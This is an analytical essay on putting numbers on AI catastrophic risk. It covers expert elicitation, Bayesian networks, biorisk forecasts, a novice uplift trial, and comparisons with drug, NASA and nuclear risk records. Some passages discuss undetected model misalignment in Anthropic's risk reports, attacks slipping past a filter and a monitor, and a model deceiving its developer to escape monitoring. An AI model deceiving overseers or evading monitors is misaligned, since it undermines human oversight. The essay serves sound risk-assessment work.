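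Step three is to fill in the "without AI" column. The numbers come from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews them. To test the review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, as well as the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests that a competent reviewer will notice a bad number when the argument for it is also bad, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

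The column with AI is harder to fill in because there are few records of how much AI has changed each factor. In step four, Murray and colleagues therefore choose an indicator for each factor, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. The tasks must resemble the step in question, people in the field must take the benchmark seriously, and the best models must still score well below the maximum. The last condition is hard to meet for long. For example, Astra scored 100% on an existing test of offensive skill, which would disqualify that test.

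In step five, experts link the benchmark to the factor. They imagine a model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at anything harder, then estimate the factor for criminals who have access to it. They repeat this for about five difficulty levels. If they estimate an attacker's chance of success at 7% for the second level and 11% for the third, a model halfway between the two gets an estimate of 9%.

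The IDEA protocol is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare combination of skills.

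### Carrying the uncertainty through

Step six combines the answers by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor, choosing values the expert thinks more likely more often, then calculates the damage and repeats the process thousands of times. If 1,500 of 10,000 runs give damage above $500 million, the estimated chance of exceeding that amount is 15%. A regulator could compare this probability directly with a limit, which isn't possible with a benchmark score.

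The simulation can give a different answer from multiplying best guesses. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost from $0.4 million to $4 million, the average is $1.4 million. Using only the most likely value would underestimate the total cost by more than a quarter.

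The simulation also takes all the values in a run from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate, and another expects 3,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. They predict 20 and 300 successful attacks, an average of 160. Choosing an expert at random separately for each value would lower the average to 2,000 × 6% = 120, because half the runs would combine one expert's high estimate with the other's low one.

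Even so, the result can look more certain than it should. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of each of the four factors to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent and the curves have a suitable shape, the expert can be 90% sure of the total to within a factor of four, or between $49 million and $778 million in the example. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total could be off by a factor of sixteen.

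Some of the errors are probably correlated. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals may attempt an attack as it becomes easier, and that their model leaves out this link. They also give zero probability to routes they haven't listed. They expect to underestimate the total when a few enormous losses account for much of the damage, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not the spread of individual losses. These simplifications mostly lower the estimate.

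Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk and recommends describing the chances of exceeding different levels of loss. Murray and colleagues' method can do that, but it is weak on very large losses, which is a problem for anyone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

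The method's best feature is that its predictions can be publicly disproved. If it predicts that AI will raise the damage from some kind of attack tenfold, and consistent records show no rise, something in the model needs fixing. For cyber attacks, such a test could be possible within a few years.

### Experts, simulated experts and networks

This method depends mostly on the link between benchmark and harm, and the evidence for that link is thin. An earlier paper by Murray and others, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), describes a workshop in which specialists translated results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from security competitions, into probabilities for part of a cyber attack. The researchers call the result a preliminary demonstration. They think people could use it for rough estimates about future models, and suggest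 repeating it with more participants, more discussion time and more steps of the attack.

Human experts are expensive, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its answers agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. Its estimates of the effect of the same AI models, based on two different hacking benchmarks, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Five characters played by one model will probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people.

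Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want to use more kinds of evidence. They criticise companies' cyber thresholds for relying on capability tests or narrow scenarios with little connection to what attackers do. Some real attacks using AI can now be studied. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding tool to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

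They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts connected by arrows. Each fact has a probability that depends on the facts with arrows pointing to it, so someone who learns more about one fact can update the probabilities of the others.

A small invented network for fraudulent emails shows how this works. There is a 40% chance that a new model makes such emails much more convincing. If it does, 10% of campaigns succeed, and otherwise 4% do. The overall success rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4% = 6.4%. Researchers then run an experiment that would find an effect 80% of the time if there is one and 20% of the time if there isn't. It finds one. The chance that the emails are more convincing rises to

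(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

and the expected success rate rises to 8.4%. An incident report or a new benchmark score could enter the network in the same way.

Both proposals combine estimates in a Bayesian network. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks because they are cheap and cover many models, while Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on mixing sources and updating as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with fraudulent emails but don't propose a specific threshold. Both approaches still need someone to supply numbers like the 80% and 20%, which may be no easier to guess than the risk itself.

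### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biological weapons are a harder case because attacks are so rare. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute approached the question more directly by asking 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% a year.

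The institute also asked what the risk would be if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median specialist's estimate rose to 1.5% a year. At constant rates, the chance of such an epidemic over ten years would be 14% instead of 3%. With safeguards that included screening synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4% a year.

Most of the specialists expected models to take years to do that well on the test. The institute then worked with the test's developers and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The condition in the forecast had therefore been met, and the forecast now applied to the present. The specialists' error about the speed of AI progress is a reason for some doubt about their other answers, though predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from judging what a terrorist could do with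 it.

The median doesn't show how far apart the answers are, which can matter more than the median itself. If five experts answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1.5%, 5% and 20%, the median would be 1.5% and the average 5.4%. A government that used the average would be relying mostly on its most worried adviser, but if it used the median, its plans would be the same whether that adviser had said 2% or 20%.

The forecast can still be useful if it is only roughly right. The median rose by 1.2 percentage points. Britain treats the transport of dangerous substances as unacceptably risky if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is above 1 in 10,000. The increase in the forecast is 120 times that limit, and the event would be at least a hundred times as deadly. Even if the specialists' estimate of the increase was ten times too high, the true increase would still be twelve times the limit. The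 comparison is loose because the forecast covers the whole world and every AI model, while the limit covers one industry in one country.

### A trial with 153 novices

These forecasts assume that a model with a high score on written questions about laboratory work can help someone do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this assumption by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks with either AI models or only the internet.

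About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.06). But with five tasks, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would show a gap that large by luck.

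The trial found no significant difference, but it had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The published percentages imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates that runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. In relative terms, AI could have cut the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. If AI doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

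Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which uses more of the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but AI may also have made success slightly less likely.

The trial is evidence against the idea that an AI model from mid-2025 could make most novices competent, since about 95% of the participants with access to one failed to finish the core tasks. But the trial doesn't rule out that access doubles a small success rate, and it can't show what models from late 2026 would do or how much they would help people with some training.

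The trial's 1.4 is also not directly comparable with the fivefold rise in the median forecast, because the forecast covers everything from the decision to attempt an attack to its consequences. If AI made each of three steps 1.7 times as likely to succeed, the overall probability would rise almost fivefold, and 1.7 is well within the trial's interval. A forecaster who had been thinking mainly of novices should probably lower the 1.5% somewhat after seeing the trial. The size of the change depends on how much of the risk comes from novices, which can't be determined from a single overall forecast. That is a reason to split the risk into factors, as Murray and colleagues do.

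### Anthropic's calculation in words

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 treats misalignment in a similar way, but mostly without the numbers. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards don't prevent. For each kind of misalignment, this is

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The report applies the formula to three kinds of misalignment and adds their risks together. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models already have. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, affecting behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. Anthropic also considers harm by routes it hasn't analysed and misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, and argues that the risk from each is low.

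| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Mowshowitz calls this formula an accounting identity. He agrees that it is true by definition, but he doesn't see how anyone could measure its terms. That is a fair criticism of using the formula to calculate risk, but the formula is still useful for organising an argument. For example, a reader who thinks pervasive misalignment is more likely than Anthropic does can see which part of the total this would change.

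The core argument has no numbers for "low" or "very low", so a reader can't calculate the change. For pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 50 and "somewhat likely" mitigation to leave 40% of the harm. Another might read them as 1 in 10,000 and 20%. Both could agree with Anthropic, but the first would expect 0.8% of the possible harm and the second 0.002%, which is 400 times less.

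The grades also depend on one another. Several assume that Anthropic would have noticed serious misalignment if its models had it. If that is wrong, the chance of misalignment and the share left unmitigated would both be higher than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together. Mowshowitz similarly argues, about the "somewhat likely" in the table, that pervasive misalignment, if it exists, has gone undetected and is therefore hard to mitigate.

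### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall risk grade has changed slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models released by that summer to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same grade. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised the grade to "low".

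A verbal grade can hide how much a risk has changed, as it did in the April report. Anthropic thought the risk had gone up but kept the same main label. The extra wording gave the direction of the change but not its size, so an outsider can't tell whether the rise in April was larger or smaller than the one in August that did change the label.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic intended to keep for internal use. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the higher grade to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims still implied a very low risk from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic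 had analysed, but the company raised the overall grade because it was less sure of those claims.

This may sound like excessive caution, but it is how probabilities should work. Suppose Anthropic's argument implies a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900, eleven times the figure in the argument. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Further evidence for the 1 in 10,000 would barely change the total, whereas an incident that raised the chance of a mistake from 10% to 20% would nearly double it.

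Mowshowitz agreed that the total risk was "low" and added that it could not have been rated lower. Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. This reasoning works with verbal ratings because it only requires ranking them, but a ranking can't show whether several "low" risks together still count as low.

### Are numbers falsely precise?

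The case against putting numbers on any of this is strong. A reader who sees "1.5% a year" may treat it like an insurance company's accident rate, when it is the median answer from a few dozen people about something that has hardly ever happened. The $194 million in the ransom example is given to three digits, although any of its inputs could be off by a factor of two. People also tend to repeat numbers without the warnings attached to them. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

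Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numbers. Using words also doesn't avoid the need to guess a probability. Suppose a company turns down $50 million of safeguards that would prevent half the loss from a possible $100 billion disaster. If it cares about the whole loss, it has acted as though the chance of disaster were below 0.1%, even if no one there mentioned a percentage. Calling the risk "low" hides that estimate, so other people can't ask why it isn't 0.5%.

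I think the reply is stronger, but it only supports using numbers rather than words. It doesn't justify a single figure when the estimate should be a wide range. A company could publish a band, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and say which parts came from data and which from opinion. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Wisakanto and others, who use bands that span orders of magnitude. Publishing a band that wide would not present the estimate as a measurement, and later evidence could still contradict it. The Opus 4.6 survey also used a band, but "under 50%" was too wide to help with the decision.

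A company has a reason to understate risk when a decision such as a release depends on its estimate, whether the estimate is a number or a verbal grade such as "low" or "moderate". Outsiders are more likely to catch this with numbers, because they can compare the inputs with those for the previous model.

Anthropic could define its grades as probability ranges, which would make them much more informative without requiring a new method. For instance, "very low" could mean less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" less than 1 in 1,000. Readers might think those figures far too optimistic, but they would know what probability Anthropic was claiming.

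## Does the pipeline record carry over to AI risk?

Drug companies and sales teams can count what happened to earlier projects at each stage. If AI developers could do the same at each capability threshold, they could state a probability of harm without relying so heavily on expert opinion. A stage's past frequency is a usable probability for a new case if five conditions hold:

- There are many past cases like the new one.
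- The stage meant the same thing then as it does now.
- Someone recorded the final outcome.
- Outcomes arrive soon enough to correct a bad estimate.
- The test at the gate bears on the final outcome.

| Condition | Drug phases | Sales stages | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many comparable cases | Yes, thousands | Often, at larger firms | No, a handful of borderline models |
| Stable definitions | Mostly | Depends on the firm and the seller | No, companies keep revising them |
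| Observed final outcome | Yes, approved or not | Yes, won or lost | No catastrophe so far |
| Timely feedback | Slow, about ten years | Yes, usually months | No |
| Relevant gate tests | Yes, especially in phase III | Weak if stages record only what the seller did | Partly, since tests measure ability and not harm |

A drug company learns the result of each phase long before approval and can correct its rates one phase at a time, which makes the slow feedback less of a problem. Sales teams often have badly defined stages, but they soon find out whether they won the deal and can correct a bad percentage. AI developers also have trouble with definitions, and they have no final outcome they can use to find their mistakes.

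The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk is low. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, but the bound is loose. Ten years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above 26%. The specialists' median forecast for a human-caused epidemic with highly capable AI was 1.5% a year. If that were the true chance, a decade without one would be 86% likely. It would take about 200 years without one to show that the chance was below 1.5%, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

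How well the gate tests can be used to estimate harm depends on the type of risk. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert companies' thresholds into expected harm. They made a rough calculation for cyber attacks, using inputs they describe as their own illustrative assumptions. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical estimate.

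### Numbers, methods and behaviour

The numbers from pipelines don't carry over to AI risk. The 55% of drugs that pass phase III can't be used as the chance that a model at the third level will cause harm. The usual error in sales experts' estimates can't be used to correct AI estimates either, because the sales evidence shows errors in both directions. Rezazadeh's sellers were too pessimistic, while managers who used 75% for submitted proposals were too optimistic.

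The methods carry over better than the record does, because the arithmetic of conditional probabilities is the same for a drug trial and a cyber attack. A Brier score also works for any forecast that somebody can later check. But a company can't use these methods to get a frequency if it has no cases to count.

The lessons about behaviour have the strongest support. Small drug companies moved weak cancer drugs into later trials, and sellers changed their ratings to suit their own interests. A drug company wants its drug to reach the next stage, while an AI company would rather its model did not reach the next level, but both want the result that lets the project continue. This shared incentive is a good reason to fix criteria in advance and have outsiders check the results, but it isn't evidence that any particular company has misjudged a model.

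### Technology readiness levels

Two other fields have come closer to what AI developers need. One is spacecraft engineering, where NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s to compare the maturity of different technologies. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 9 the system has flown a successful mission. Like AI capability levels, these are ordered descriptions without probabilities.

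Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, worked out what the levels implied for delays. They used records from 28 NASA programmes. For each one, they averaged the readiness of its components at the start, giving expensive components more weight, and rounded down to a whole number. They then calculated

slippage = (actual duration − planned duration) / planned duration

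| Level at start | Average slippage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

On these averages, a programme planned for five years would take almost nine if it started at level 4, and about five years and four months if it started at level 8.

Dubos and colleagues also estimated the probability of a delay. They fitted smooth curves to the average and worst slippage, assumed that slippage at each level follows a bell curve, and took its standard deviation to be a quarter of the range. By this method, a manager starting at level 6 would need to add 43% to the schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing on time.

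Twenty-eight cases were enough to show this because every programme has a duration, so each one adds information whether it went well or badly. For a disaster that happens in one programme in a thousand, a sample of 28 would have a 97% chance of including no examples.

The estimates are still rough because there are only about six programmes at each level. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on schedule, while the fitted curve for the worst cases puts slippage at level 4 above 200%. The level therefore predicts average slippage much better than it predicts the slippage of any one programme. The 43% margin is probably too low, because it assumes that the six values span four standard deviations. Six values from a bell curve typically span about 2.5, which would raise the margin to about 51%.

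An average level can also hide the component that causes the delay. A spacecraft with nine mature instruments and one immature one has a high average, but it can't launch until the last instrument is ready. In later work, Dubos and Saleh treated a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies and studied how the mix of levels affected its schedule. A single score for an AI model's biology skills can likewise hide the one skill that an attacker still lacks.

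### Nuclear near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a problem more like that of AI developers, because it wants to know the chance of something that almost never happens. Its accident precursor programme estimates how close lesser failures came to damaging a reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

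Analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. They then mark whatever actually failed as failed and leave everything else at its usual probability. Suppose an imaginary plant loses outside power. It has two backup generators, each with a 3% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that staff can't restore power in time. The chance of core damage is

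0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00009

If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the chance is

1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

The second event is 33 times as serious, although both might end with the lights back on and nobody hurt.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000 (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). An event at the Davis-Besse plant in June 1985 reached 1 in 100. The plant lost its main supply of cooling water to the steam generators, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly.

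This takes a lot of data. Plants have to report many kinds of failure to the NRC, which also needs equipment failure rates and a risk model of each plant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. A first screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. The NRC found a tenth precursor through an inspection.

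The longer record allows a crude check. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* covers 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. The probability of core damage was above 1 in a million for 262 of them, above 1 in 1,000 for 26, above 1 in 100 for five and above 1 in 10 for three. The probabilities add up to between 0.4 and 3.6 expected core-damage accidents, depending on where each event lay within its band. The United States had one, at Three Mile Island. The agreement is reassuring but weak, because the range is wide and the three worst events may include Three Mile Island itself.

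A few events dominate these totals. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. If those two contributed equally, missing one would have lowered the total by about a third.

The estimates also depend on what the plant models include. Most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, and the NRC finished adding earthquakes only in 2017. Analysts can miss overlapping failures, since plants don't usually have to report the loss of one backup when others remain. In the imaginary plant, a 0.5% chance of a single fault disabling both generators would add 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 to the risk, more than five times the original figure.

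AI developers would have a harder time building the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a plant might fail, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this the main limit on current risk analysis, and proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios while another independently estimates their probability and damage. That would add scenarios to the list, but no one could tell how many were still missing.

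### What AI developers could count

Developers could still test their judgement on events that happen more often than catastrophes, for example by comparing evaluation scores with the results of later uplift trials. Before the trial with 153 novices, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with excellent records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

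The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong, because it implied about 21 successes and there were four. The forecast that AI would roughly double the completion rate is harder to reject, because only nine people across both groups succeeded.

With so few successes, counting completed tasks isn't very useful. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, which show partial progress that completion counts miss. The AI group did better on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who fall behind at one step also miss the later ones.

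The main obstacle is that there are too few trials. *GovAI's Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months. At that rate, it would take 14 years to match the 28 NASA programmes. Adding results from different kinds of study wouldn't help much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI could match or beat experts on computer-based tasks, but the laboratory results were very different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, simulated and laboratory studies.

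People can also conclude too much from small trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with the help of either Reflection's model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Because the sample was small and had a significant outlier, Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model gave novices material help. But those problems make the results uncertain for both models, so they don't support ruling out material help from either.

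Safeguard failures are much easier to count, because testers can try thousands of attacks in a few days. Suppose a filter misses 8.5% of attacks and a separate monitor misses 10%. If the misses were independent, 0.85% of attacks would get past both. But the disguises that work against the filter may also work against the monitor. If the monitor misses 40% of the attacks that get past the filter, 3.4% of all attacks get past both. A developer can measure that 40% directly by testing the monitor only on attacks that got past the filter.

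Incidents after release would be the closest thing to nuclear precursors. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. The European Union's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California and New York share a definition that also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. But neither state requires anything like the nuclear industry's routine reports of failed equipment.

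Even with more reports, people would have to agree on how to count them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one failure that affects many people is one incident or many. If a single flaw lets 200 users past a safeguard, counting each user separately could make the incident rate up to 200 times higher.

It is also hard to tell how much AI has added to the damage from cyber crime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A $50 billion increase due to AI would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Reported losses, such as the $16.6 billion in complaints to the FBI in 2024, cover only a fraction of the damage but could show a trend, as long as victims' reporting habits stay the same. Jackson and colleagues add that incident records often don't include whether the attackers used AI.

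Developers could use these events to calibrate the people who judge thresholds. Before each release, they would write down probabilities for results due within months, such as whether outside testers will defeat a safeguard within 50 hours, or whether novices with the model will grow cells at least 1.5 times as often as novices without it. An outsider would score the forecasts. A company that made 20 forecasts for each of five releases in a year would have 100. If these were largely independent, they would be about enough to detect that the company's probabilities were ten points too low on average. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of an uplift trial before using those results to update the risk model.

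A good record on such forecasts would make a company's judgements about its models more credible, but it wouldn't establish the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a company knows to within a factor of 1.5 how much its model helps an attacker and how often its safeguards fail. If its estimate of how many people will attempt an attack could be ten times too high or too low, its estimate of the total risk could be off by at least as much.

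### Can any frequency keep up with AI?

The obvious objection is that AI changes too fast for this to work. By the time anyone has counted enough cases, developers will have released better models, attackers will have found new methods and defenders will have responded. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, most of which describe one likely attack against a fixed defence. The trial with 153 novices ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If a model's usefulness to novices doubled every six months, the results would have been out of date by a factor of two when they were published.

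Frequencies change over time in other fields too, and people keep using them. The likelihood of approval for new drugs has fallen by about 30% since BIO's 2006–2015 figures, but a company can correct for that by using newer data. In a 1990s report on precursors from 1982–83, the NRC warned that later changes to plants might have made some of those events much less likely or impossible, but it kept the precursor programme and revised its models.

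This reply works only if outcomes arrive faster than the rates change. Safeguard tests easily meet this condition, because a developer can repeat them within days of changing a model. Laboratory trials may not, and forecasts of catastrophe don't. Jackson and colleagues report that most workshop participants favoured updating risk models whenever the evidence changes substantially, rather than only at fixed intervals. Examples of such changes include the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Some participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

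A record linking test scores to uplift could also remain useful while AI models improve quickly, provided that models with the same score kept giving people about the same amount of help. NASA's technology advanced for decades, but the analysis by Dubos and colleagues depended on whether programmes starting at level 6 kept slipping by similar amounts. The relationship between scores and uplift could still change as people gain practice with the models. Hong and colleagues found that novices struggled to get accurate, task-specific answers, so more practised users might get more help from a model with the same score. Once a test is saturated, researchers would also have to start again with a harder one.
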